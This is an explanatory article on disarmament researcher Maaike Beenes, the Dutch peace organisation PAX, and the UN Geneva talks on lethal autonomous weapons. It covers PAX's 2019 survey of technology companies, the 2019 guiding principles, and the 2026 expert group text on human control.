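# Maaike Beenes, PAX and the Geneva Talks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

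## Who are Maaike Beenes and PAX, and what are the Geneva talks?

Maaike Beenes is a disarmament researcher and campaigner who worked for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, in the late 2010s. PAX helped found Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after a person activates them. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have not yet agreed on any binding rule. Their latest attempt ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to keep talking for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

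### Beenes's work on weapons and money

In an undated biography from about 2018, PAX describes Beenes as a member of its humanitarian disarmament programme who studied financial institutions' investments in makers of controversial weapons, mainly nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. She also took part in the negotiations on the 2017 nuclear ban treaty for PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN, a coalition of several hundred organisations that PAX helps lead, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. PAX did not list autonomous weapons among her subjects. Its project leader for those is Daan Kayser.

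Her dated publications are from 2018 and 2019. PAX credits her and Susi Snyder with the 2018 edition of *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a report on the financing of nuclear weapons, and Beenes alone with *Beyond the Bomb* (2019), on investors that exclude nuclear weapon producers. A report on cluster munitions came out between the two. These are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over an area the size of a football stadium. Many of the explosives fail to go off and lie on the ground like landmines.

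For *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) listed seven producers, in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, and searched for every type of investment in them between January 2015 and April 2018. They found 88 financial institutions with about 8.7 billion US dollars invested in these companies, down from 166 institutions and 31 billion dollars in the previous year's edition. Much of the fall, according to the report, occurred because two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, had declared that they no longer made cluster munitions, so investments in them were no longer counted. Beenes and Uiterwaal attribute the companies' exit "at least partly" to pressure from the financial sector, which may well be right, though a count of investors can't establish it.

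The cluster munition treaty forbids its members to assist anyone in making the weapons, and Beenes and Uiterwaal also argued in the report that lending money to a producer is a form of assistance. The treaty text does not mention investment, so they listed the 35 governments that shared their reading by the end of 2018, and the 11 that had written some form of the prohibition into national law. They urged other states to declare the same reading because they believed repeated statements build up a norm.

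Beenes's programme takes its name from an approach that *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Rafferty and Zwijnenburg, 2019) defines as using norms to prevent and remedy the harm that arms do to people and the environment. It puts the safety of individuals before the security of states, whereas older arms control mostly tried to keep rival arsenals in balance. Three treaties are the usual models. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans all antipersonnel landmines because they keep maiming civilians long after a war. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010 (Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, 2018). The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed in 2017. In each case, willing governments and NGO coalitions wrote the ban without waiting for the biggest military powers, and the United States,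 Russia and China have joined none of the three. Critics take that as proof that such treaties miss the countries that matter. Beenes and Uiterwaal answered that a ban also affects outsiders through stigma: around 150 states condemn the use of cluster munitions in a yearly UN resolution, and Orbital ATK, a company from a country outside the treaty, said that the weapon had no place in a modern army. However, the seven remaining producers were also all in countries outside the treaty.

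### PAX and the coalition

PAX grew out of two peace movements, Pax Christi and the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV), according to the Asser Institute's announcement that Janne Nijman was joining the PAX supervisory board. According to PAX's *Killer Robots*, the organisation first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, two years before the members of the CCW put the subject on their agenda. In 2013, PAX and other NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. PAX has attended the Geneva talks since they opened in 2014.

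The coalition has since become far larger than any of its founders. By May 2025 it had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), delivered at a UN meeting in New York. PAX speaks in Geneva under its own name, but sometimes one of its staff speaks for the whole campaign. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death*, written more than ten years into the talks, reports that PAX employee Roos Boer delivered a statement on the campaign's behalf. A position read out by a PAX employee is therefore not always PAX's alone, and neither PAX's position nor the campaign's is necessarily Beenes's own view.

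### How the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980, and 128 states now belong to it. Frank Slijper of PAX wrote in a report from the first Geneva meeting that its purpose is to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text covers how states join, meet and amend the treaty, while almost all the rules on weapons are in five attached protocols. These deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to become a member, and a protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. Members can therefore add a rule about a new weapon without reopening the old ones.

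The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 and in force since 1998, is the most encouraging one for campaigners against autonomous weapons. It bans the use of laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently, and forbids members to transfer them to anyone. States agreed to the ban before any army had used these lasers widely, and the law of war rarely bans a weapon before it has claimed victims. The ban is narrow, because armies may still use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs, even if someone is accidentally blinded, provided they take feasible precautions against it.

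Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons too, but these are harder to define than blinding lasers. A blinding laser is one kind of device with one intended effect, so a drafter can describe it in a sentence. Autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can build into a drone, a missile or a gun turret, and sometimes add later by changing the software. Supporters of a sixth protocol therefore have to specify how much autonomy is too much.

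### From informal meetings to a group of experts

The CCW's member states, which the treaty calls "High Contracting Parties", meet every year. About every five years they hold a review conference, which can set the direction of the treaty and launch negotiations. Between these meetings, groups of experts do the detailed work under a mandate from the members. The members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

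Discussion of autonomous weapons began at the lowest level of this process, in informal meetings that could not make decisions. In 2013 the annual meeting asked its chair to convene an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met for four days in May 2014. Two more meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016, and each produced a report for the annual meeting.

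The 2016 review conference then made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The members still disagreed widely about what the problem was, so they kept the group's task vague, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The GGE was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", a mandate that allowed it to recommend a treaty but not to negotiate one.

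The mandate also sets how many days the GGE meets. For 2019 the members allowed seven days, three fewer than in 2018, so the chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal sessions to make up the difference.

At the end of its sessions, the GGE tries to adopt a report, again by consensus, and sends it to the annual meeting, which can endorse the contents and renew or change the mandate. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 followed this process. The GGE agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018, removed the word "possible" and added an eleventh in 2019, and the annual meeting adopted the result that November. In 2021, the report was due to go to a review conference, but the experts could not agree on how to record their discussions. The chair therefore attached a personal summary, and the review conference had the group continue its work for another year.

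For 2024 and 2025 the members gave the GGE a more ambitious mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected provisional wording in what delegates call a rolling text. An "instrument" could still mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and the review conference of November 2026 left that question open. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a compromise that gives countries two years to suggest rules, which might be binding or optional.

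Despite its name, the GGE is open to international organisations and NGOs, as well as to all member states and, as observers, other states. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin contrast this with expert groups under the UN General Assembly, which admit only UN member states. NGOs can submit papers and take the floor. Slijper reported that PAX, Human Rights Watch and the Nobel Women's Initiative all made statements in the opening session of 2014. But NGOs have no part in the decision, and their access is limited. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* recounts that the annual meeting of November 2022 and the GGE session of May 2023 both ran out of official time and continued informally, and that Russia then insisted that civil society leave. The 2022 meeting had reached no agreement by the end of its formal time, so the campaigners missed the part in which the states settled on a text.

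### What counts as an autonomous weapon

PAX defines autonomous weapons as systems that detect a target and apply force to it based on sensor inputs rather than direct human inputs. After someone activates the weapon, there is a period when it can attack without anyone's approval, and the user does not know exactly where or when it will do so. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* notes that some such weapons have existed for years, but with tight limits on the type of system and on where and how long it operates.

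PAX's example is the Kargu, a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it, a type of weapon armies call a loitering munition. Fighters used the Kargu in Libya, and UN investigators wrote that its users had programmed it to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", meaning it could still strike after losing its radio link to the operator. This describes how the drone was set up, and does not establish that a Kargu ever chose and killed a person on its own. Human Rights Watch (2024) is more cautious than PAX about loitering munitions in general, and wrote that those in use in Libya, Ukraine and elsewhere were "not completely autonomous", since human operators still decided on the targets and supervised the attacks. The same drone can be autonomous or not, depending on how its user sets it.

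Governments have no agreed definition either. By 2019 most delegations in Geneva accepted that the discussion should be about autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and that autonomy comes in degrees. India suggested that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, should be a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Russia wanted to discuss only future systems with advanced artificial intelligence, and in a late-night session in August 2019 its delegation repeatedly denied that autonomy was a key characteristic. A Kargu that follows the program its operator loaded before take-off does not redefine its mission, so under India's test any new rule would probably not cover it, whereas PAX's definition covers it if it can attack on its sensors alone.

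### Meaningful human control

PAX wants states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, which it calls fundamentally unacceptable, and to regulate the other weapons that fit the broad definition. Campaigners separate the two groups of weapons by meaningful human control, their standard for how far people must understand a use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it.

If the Kargu's radio link is open, an operator can look at the camera picture, confirm that the object below is a military truck, and call off the attack when a child walks up to it. An operator who works with the link closed chooses an area and a kind of target, but can't intervene after that. A person still launched the drone, so there was some human control, but the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that limited.

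Besides a live link, limits on a weapon's use can also act as a safeguard. In 2023 the GGE concluded that states should limit the types of target that such weapons can engage, and how long and how widely they can operate. The operator of a drone that may attack only tanks has a fair idea of what will happen if it flies for five minutes over an empty stretch of desert, but not if it flies for an afternoon over a town. How tight the limits must be for control to count as meaningful is a matter of judgement.

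Some governments object to the phrase for roughly that reason. Australia and the United States argued in 2019 that people could read "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The United States preferred "human judgement", a term from a Pentagon directive that asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. An officer who thinks carefully before launching a Kargu with its link closed might meet that standard. PAX and the coalition would also require the officer to know where the drone was likely to strike and to be able to stop it.

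## What did Beenes and PAX bring to the talks?

Beenes's one known contribution to the debate on autonomous weapons is *Don’t be evil?*, a survey of technology companies that she wrote with Frank Slijper, Alice Beck and Daan Kayser and that PAX published in August 2019. She appears to have published no speech, interview or article about the Geneva talks themselves, so her opinion of them is unknown. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) lists Slijper as the only PAX delegate at the annual CCW meeting in November 2019, though Beenes may have attended other sessions. Slijper (2019) thanked Beenes, Beck and Kayser in *Slippery Slope*, a report on the arms industry that PAX published that same month.

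It is unclear which parts of the survey are Beenes's work, but its method resembles that of the PAX reports on investors. The researchers picked an industry, asked each company for its position, published the results by company name and presented the best performers as a model for the rest.

### A survey of fifty companies

The survey belonged to a PAX project named Reprogramming War, a series of four reports on who might become involved in developing autonomous weapons. Its 50 companies came from 12 countries. Some were large technology groups or hardware makers, and others worked on AI software, pattern recognition, drones and drone swarms, or ground robots. PAX asked all of them about their current activities and policies on lethal autonomous weapons. In the accompanying press release, PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, it listed the three questions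 behind the grades:

- Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
- Does it work on relevant military projects?
- Has it committed itself not to contribute to such weapons?

PAX rated 21 companies of "high concern" because they had relevant technology and military projects but had made no commitment to keep their technology out of these weapons. Seven earned the grade of "best practice" by clearly making that commitment. The remaining 22 were of "medium concern", which the press release doesn't define. Presumably that grade went to companies whose military work PAX could not establish, or whose replies were reassuring but fell short of a commitment.

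Google was the best known of the seven. Thousands of its workers signed an open letter in April 2018 against the company's part in a US Defense Department project, and Google did not seek to renew the contract, according to the Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*. Later that year it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". Google told PAX that it had since set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals, and had carried out more than 100 reviews.

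The other companies PAX presented as good examples had made different kinds of promises. VisionLabs, which makes recognition software, said its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. Animal Dynamics pointed to its company charter and its relationship with Oxford University, and said it would not weaponise its products. SoftBank, then the owner of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technology for military use. The VisionLabs promise is the easiest of these to enforce, because a customer who used its software for military purposes would be in breach of contract.

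PAX placed Amazon and Microsoft in the group of highest concern because both worked on relevant technology and would not say what limits they set. It had not found either company building an autonomous weapon, but Slijper asked publicly why they were not denying it. Four smaller companies also failed to answer repeated requests to define their position: AerialX of Canada, and Anduril, Clarifai and Palantir of the United States.

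PAX asked companies to make a public commitment and support it with a clear policy. It also asked them to tell employees what their work was for and to let them discuss their concerns openly. The request to inform employees makes sense after the Google letter, since engineers can object to a military project only if they know they are working on one.

### What the grades could and could not measure

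PAX graded companies on their public statements, policies, known military contracts and replies to its letters. It could not inspect their code or read classified contracts. A company could therefore leave the bottom group by publishing a policy, even if it kept all its military customers. A company with no interest in weapons could remain in that group if it did other defence work and ignored PAX's letters.

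Two companies could sell the same image recognition software to the same army and get different grades because one has a page on its website promising never to contribute to killer robots and the other has never discussed the matter. The grades are a fair measure of which companies have made themselves answerable, and PAX said its aim was to get companies to publish policies. But a reader would take "high concern" to mean that a company is among the most dangerous, which the grades measure poorly.

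The publicity made this worse. PAX wrote that Amazon and Microsoft "might be" putting the world at risk, but the Agence France-Presse story carried by the South China Morning Post said that, according to the report, Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were "putting the world at risk through killer robot development". A month later, in *Don’t Be Evil*, an opinion piece in the Clingendael Spectator, PAX described the danger as companies becoming involved, perhaps unintentionally, which is closer to what the survey could support.

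PAX accepted Google's principle as a clear commitment, but a stricter grader might not have, because the principle depended on a technology's "principal purpose". Software that finds vehicles in drone footage may have surveillance as its principal purpose, even if an army later connects it to a missile.

The grades are now out of date. Google rewrote its principles in February 2025 and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, so it no longer makes the commitment that earned it the top grade. It now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves room for military work. SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics to the carmaker Hyundai in 2021, and a promise by SoftBank does not bind Hyundai. A company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it wants, which is a large part of the case for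 a treaty.

### The release on the eve of the August 2019 session

PAX released the survey on Monday 19 August 2019, and the GGE opened a two-day session in Geneva the next morning. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the coalition, had announced the survey to the group's chair at an informal consultation on 15 August. She cited it as an example of research by the campaign's members and said the coalition would send 45 people from 20 organisations to the session (Wareham, 2019, *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

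In the same statement Wareham complained that the talks had become "more technical and less values-based" since they turned formal. Although the survey covered software and robotics companies, it raised a question about values by asking what they would refuse to build. It also showed diplomats that many of the relevant engineers worked outside the arms industry, so a rule written only with missile manufacturers in mind would not cover them.

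There is no evidence that it changed any delegation's position. The companies were not part of the negotiations, and the states were arguing over the wording of the guiding principles and the next mandate.

### Research for the delegates

By then, PAX had been taking research and arguments to Geneva for five years. Slijper (2014) reported in *Killer robots to remain science fiction?* that both campaigners and diplomats had found the first meeting unusually lively for a forum that people often dismissed. He noted that diplomats hardly ever discuss weapons of the future. When the number of countries calling for a ban reached fourteen in April 2016, Kayser wrote in *Good news from Geneva!* that a ban was starting to seem inevitable.

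The number of countries in favour of a ban kept growing, and Wareham and Kantack counted thirty by October 2019. One of them was China, which wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Kayser's optimism rested on how many states were in favour, but the forum decides by consensus, so that number has little effect on the outcome.

When the formal talks opened in November 2017, PAX presented two reports. *Where to Draw the Line* dealt with the technology. It identified existing systems with automated "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. Its examples included missiles that stay in the air for some time before choosing a target, unmanned combat aircraft and ground systems. The report was useful against governments that wanted to talk only about the distant future, because if missiles already in service could pick their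 own targets, states had something to regulate straight away.

*Keeping Control*, the other report, summarised the positions of European countries. PAX returned to the subject with *Crunch Time* in 2018 and *Convergence?* in 2019. Europe was a sensible place for a Dutch organisation to campaign, because most European governments had neither joined the call for a ban nor ruled out new rules. Of the thirty countries on the coalition's list, only Austria and the Holy See were European.

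States already broadly agreed on the importance of human control, at least in words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), a newsletter in which civil society groups comment on the talks, carried an item on the two PAX reports in its issue for the opening day. According to the same issue, dozens of states had affirmed the importance of "meaningful or appropriate or adequate" human control, while 19 had endorsed a ban. This wording made the agreement loose, because a government could accept "appropriate" control and still decide for itself what was appropriate.

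European governments showed the same gap two years later, so the question mark in the title *Convergence?* was justified. In September 2019 France and Germany led an initiative in which dozens of foreign ministers endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons, yet the coalition still listed France among the states opposed to new international law. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, Ireland, Italy and Switzerland supported a non-binding political declaration. The public apparently wanted to go much further. Campaigners publicised a YouGov poll of European countries in which 73 percent favoured a ban.

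PAX staff also appeared at side events, the panels that organisations hold in the UN building alongside the official sessions. On 9 April 2018, Miriam Struyk of PAX moderated a panel for the coalition on how to define autonomous weapons. One of the five speakers, Allison Pytlak of Reaching Critical Will, said that even the term "cyber-attack" had more than 15 definitions, according to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018). A flyer from that November by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) lists Kayser alongside someone who wrote a report on why France should oppose killer robots.

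### The treaty PAX wants

PAX wants regulations alongside its ban to keep armies within legal and ethical norms, but much depends on what the ban covers. PAX describes killer robots as systems that "can" select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Read literally, that would ban the Kargu drone even when an operator is watching its camera feed. A drafter who wanted to exempt the drone would have to ban a way of using it instead. Armies would accept that more readily, but it would be much harder for outsiders to check, because a Kargu looks the same whether or not its link to the operator is open.

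The coalition takes a similar view of the treaty's structure. Wareham told the chair in August 2019 that the treaty needed both prohibitions and "positive obligations", which are things a state must do. A duty to limit how long a weapon may operate would be one. The coalition then presented its paper, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, at a side event on 13 November 2019. The paper sets out the whole campaign's position, and PAX has made its own case separately.

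PAX has responded to the worry that a treaty would restrict useful technology. Much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, and PAX's *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for regulating such technology. The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory may make chlorine to purify drinking water but not to fill shells. By analogy, a treaty on autonomous weapons could let a company sell object recognition to carmakers but ban its use in weapons that choose their own targets.

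The comparison works for the principle but less well for enforcement. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant and measure what is in the tanks, but software has no quantity to measure, and someone can copy it in seconds. PAX also proposes that a treaty put certain technologies under export controls, to stop them from contributing to violations of human rights or the law of war. Such controls could work for drones and sensors but would do little about a program that anyone can download.

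The more basic objection is that no new treaty is needed. The United States and Russia both argued in November 2019 that existing law was sufficient. The law of war already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, so using an autonomous weapon for such attacks is illegal today. PAX replies that landmines and cluster munitions should have been illegal under the same principle, yet armies used them on a massive scale for decades and killed many civilians, until treaties made the prohibition explicit.

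PAX considers national weapon reviews inadequate. In such a review, the government that wants to acquire a weapon also checks whether it would be lawful, and another government may reach the opposite answer about the same weapon. Despite decades of general principles, the users of cluster munitions did not conclude that they had to give up those weapons.

I find the history persuasive about weapons that hit the wrong people, but it doesn't reach the whole of PAX's position.

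A future weapon might tell soldiers from civilians more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old does, and it would then not obviously violate existing law. PAX would still want it banned if no person had meaningful control over the attack. That part of PAX's case is moral, and the record of landmines is not evidence for or against it.

### PAX's latest interventions

PAX's more recent statements put the moral argument first. At the September 2025 GGE session, it warned of "digital dehumanisation", in which people are reduced to data that a machine processes to decide whom to attack. It said the consequences of AI and growing autonomy in weapons were already visible in Gaza and Ukraine, and called on states to start negotiating a treaty. Roos Boer's statement for the coalition, on 3 September, addressed Box III of the chair's rolling text. PAX and its partners were by then arguing over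 the wording of a specific draft, which they could not have done in 2019.

Early in 2026 a dispute in the United States brought PAX back to the subject of its company survey. PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death?*, written during another week of talks in Geneva, describes a conflict between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic. The two had been working together until the administration demanded free rein to use the company's AI, including for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. PAX had asked companies in 2019 to say what they would not do, and Anthropic, which had done so, was now under pressure from its own government to give way. PAX took the dispute as further evidence that states urgently need to agree on rules.

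## What did the 2019 guiding principles settle?

In November 2019, the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, the closest governments came to agreed rules while Beenes worked at PAX. They confirmed that the law of war covers autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They set no bans and didn't specify how much control a person must have over an attack.

### From ten principles to eleven

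The ten "possible guiding principles" of 2018 were the points on which delegations' views had converged. In 2019 the chair tried to build on them. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), the chair's paper for an informal meeting in May arranged the draft conclusions as sub-points under each principle, and the paper for a June meeting proposed some of these conclusions as new principles. Delegations added only one, now principle (c), on "human-machine interaction".

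The phrase "human-machine interaction" came out of a disagreement. Most states spoke of "human control", but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount that the United States insisted that the group remove that term as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the removal. "Human-machine interaction" was vague enough for everyone to accept, since it covers both an engineer testing a weapon's software and a soldier calling off its attack. Under principle (c), this interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on factors including the operational context and what the weapon can do.

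The principles have no legal force of their own. States affirmed them as a guide for "the continued work of the Group" and "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A government that ignores one breaks no new obligation, but it may break the existing law that several of the principles repeat.

### The principles applied to one drone

| Subject | Principles | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
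| Existing law | (a), (h) | The law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. States should consider how the technology could help to uphold that law. |
| Human responsibility | (b), (c), (d), (i) | People stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Interaction between people and machines should keep the use of weapons lawful. Armies must operate weapons within a responsible human chain of command. Policymakers should not treat machines as if they were human. |
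| Weapon reviews | (e), (g) | A state must check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Developers should assess and reduce risks from design to deployment. |
| Security and proliferation | (f) | States that develop or buy these weapons should consider physical security, hacking, and the risk that the weapons will spread or reach terrorist groups. |
| Civilian technology | (j) | Discussions and policies within the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. |
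| Role of the CCW | (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, because it seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian concerns. |

Suppose an army programs a Kargu, the Turkish loitering munition, to attack any military truck it finds within ten square kilometres over the next hour, then cuts the radio link. The law of war applies to the launch, so the commander may not send the drone where its attack would be indiscriminate. Before adopting the Kargu, the army had to check whether the law would forbid its use, and should have considered the risk of hacking. If the drone destroys a school bus, the army can't shift the blame onto the software.

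The principles are less clear on whether the army may fly the drone over a town. The town is part of the operational context, so under principle (c) someone should take it into account. But the principle doesn't limit flying time or area, or require anyone to keep the radio link open.

Delegations had argued about these points in 2019. Several felt that human control depended on the ability to intervene after launch. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop it, and some noted that many weapons already in service don't allow real-time supervision. Another view was that a person's judgement remains valid only if it is made reasonably close in time to the attack, which would favour a five-minute flight over a five-hour one.

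The principles didn't settle the basic structure of a rule either. They are compatible with both possibilities recorded in the United Nations summary: direct human control with specific exceptions, or meaningful human control with specific prohibitions. A direct-control rule would make the Kargu's flight illegal unless an exception covered it, while a meaningful-control rule would allow the flight as long as the commander's choice of area, time and target type counted as meaningful control and no prohibition applied.

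The principles also don't address the targeting of people. If the army set the drone to look for armed men instead of trucks, all eleven principles would apply in the same way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, asked governments in *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019) whether it was legally and ethically acceptable at all to design an autonomous weapon to use force against people.

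### Article 36's commentary

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, went through the list paragraph by paragraph in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) and found that much of it restated the obvious. Under principle (a), the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no state had ever argued otherwise. The paragraph on security could apply to any weapon. The principles also never mention human rights law, which matters if police use such weapons outside a war.

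Principle (d) relies on a chain of command to ensure that someone is accountable for each attack. Moyes's most serious criticism is that if an army authorises a weapon with too much freedom of action, a commander can be accountable for a result without being reasonably responsible for it. For example, a commander might follow the Kargu's manual and stay inside the permitted area, but the drone mistakes the school bus for a truck. Someone would be accountable under principle (d), even though nobody decided to attack that bus or could have foreseen it.

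The commentary is less convincing on principle (h), the idea that new technology could help armies obey the law. According to Moyes, the United States was its main proponent. Moyes accepted that a new weapon may carry less risk for civilians than an older one, but objected to the wording because people can always comply with the law by not attacking. That is true, but it doesn't help a commander who has a lawful target and must choose between an unguided shell and a more accurate drone.

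Moyes did think principle (c) was a useful addition, though "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He also thought principle (g) might lead states to assess the cumulative harm from a type of weapon, not just the harm from each attack. He even found the warning against treating machines as human a useful reminder for campaigners, some of whom complain that a machine can't judge whether an attack is proportionate, though the law places that duty on the people who use the machine.

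### A declaration in place of a treaty

The larger, political objection was that governments could present the principles as an achievement in themselves, as Moyes thought France and Germany had done. Moyes stressed that the principles were meant to guide further work, not to be its product, and that principles (i) and (j) refer to "potential policy measures" still to come.

In the GGE, France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. In September 2019, before the CCW's annual meeting had adopted the eleven principles, the two countries attached them to their declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of states. According to Article 36, this relabelling let France and Germany argue that they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, although the principles had not changed.

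The declaration supports part of that charge. It encourages states to apply the principles worldwide and says future weapons must stay within international law and under state control, which adds little to existing commitments. But its supporters also called for the "further elaboration and expansion" of the principles and asked the GGE to develop a fuller framework.

Moyes wrote for Article 36, not for PAX or the wider coalition. The coalition judged the 2019 talks by whether they produced a mandate to negotiate. If they did not, it wanted to move negotiations to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. By that measure the talks failed, because they produced eleven principles but no mandate.

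Others were more positive. The ICRC welcomed the GGE's conclusions and singled out the new principle on human-machine interaction. It still wanted governments to decide where the limits on autonomous weapons should lie, but left open whether these should be policies, standards or binding rules. Some delegations called for technical, military and legal working groups to keep refining the principles. The chair, too, saw the principles as a possible framework for later rules, because the group's new conclusions closely matched them.

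### What the 2026 text added

The GGE later wrote a much more detailed text. Between 2024 and 2026 it spent 30 days in formal meetings on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a first draft of the final report from 7 July 2026 and a revision from 3 September. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September.

This text describes the weapons it is about, which the principles do not. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, In den Bosch, told delegates before the adoption that a system's capability was decisive, whatever its designers had intended. The description covers a system that determines which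 objects to attack when people have given it only a category of targets, such as a Kargu sent to attack any military truck it finds.

A Kargu sent after one convoy that the commander has already identified is harder to classify. In den Bosch distinguished a category from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers chose themselves. That distinction suggests that this flight falls outside the description, but the emphasis on capability suggests the opposite. This case shows why someone might ask "Consensus Without Agreement?", the subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!

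On human control, the July draft went well beyond principle (c). Bonnie Docherty listed its main requirements in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful and ethical
- operational restrictions, for example on targets, time, space and the number of engagements
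- assurance that only a human can change the system's targets or mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

An army that followed this draft would have to deliberately restrict the Kargu's flight and have a way to disable it, which a closed radio link makes difficult. These requirements address questions that principle (c) only mentions. How strict they are is still open to dispute. Türkiye, for example, stated for the record that the text did not require constant direct control or set any standard beyond the existing law of war.

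The argument over the term "human control" hadn't ended either. At the March 2026 session, the United States suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September, Docherty asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The adopted text that In den Bosch presented a week later used "control and human judgment", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, so "human" appears to apply only to "judgment".

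Unlike the principles, the July draft also contained prohibitions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) drew attention to a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. The ban would rule out using the Kargu over a busy town if the commander couldn't tell what it would hit. The ICRC connected the ban to the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so it is best understood as explaining what armies must already do.

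The ICRC wanted the draft to include two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which had appeared in earlier versions, would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after the soldiers have left, a mistake that is much less likely with a tank.

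In den Bosch's revision of 3 September instead removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other issues. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations had rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to continue with the shorter text.

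Accountability changed least. The March 2026 draft still included the statement that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. The July draft contained new practical requirements for testing in realistic conditions and for systems whose behaviour was predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If a drone attacked a school bus, traceability could help investigators find out why it selected that target. Predictability would matter more to the commander in Moyes's problem, because it affects what the commander could have known before the launch.

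### Was the objection right?

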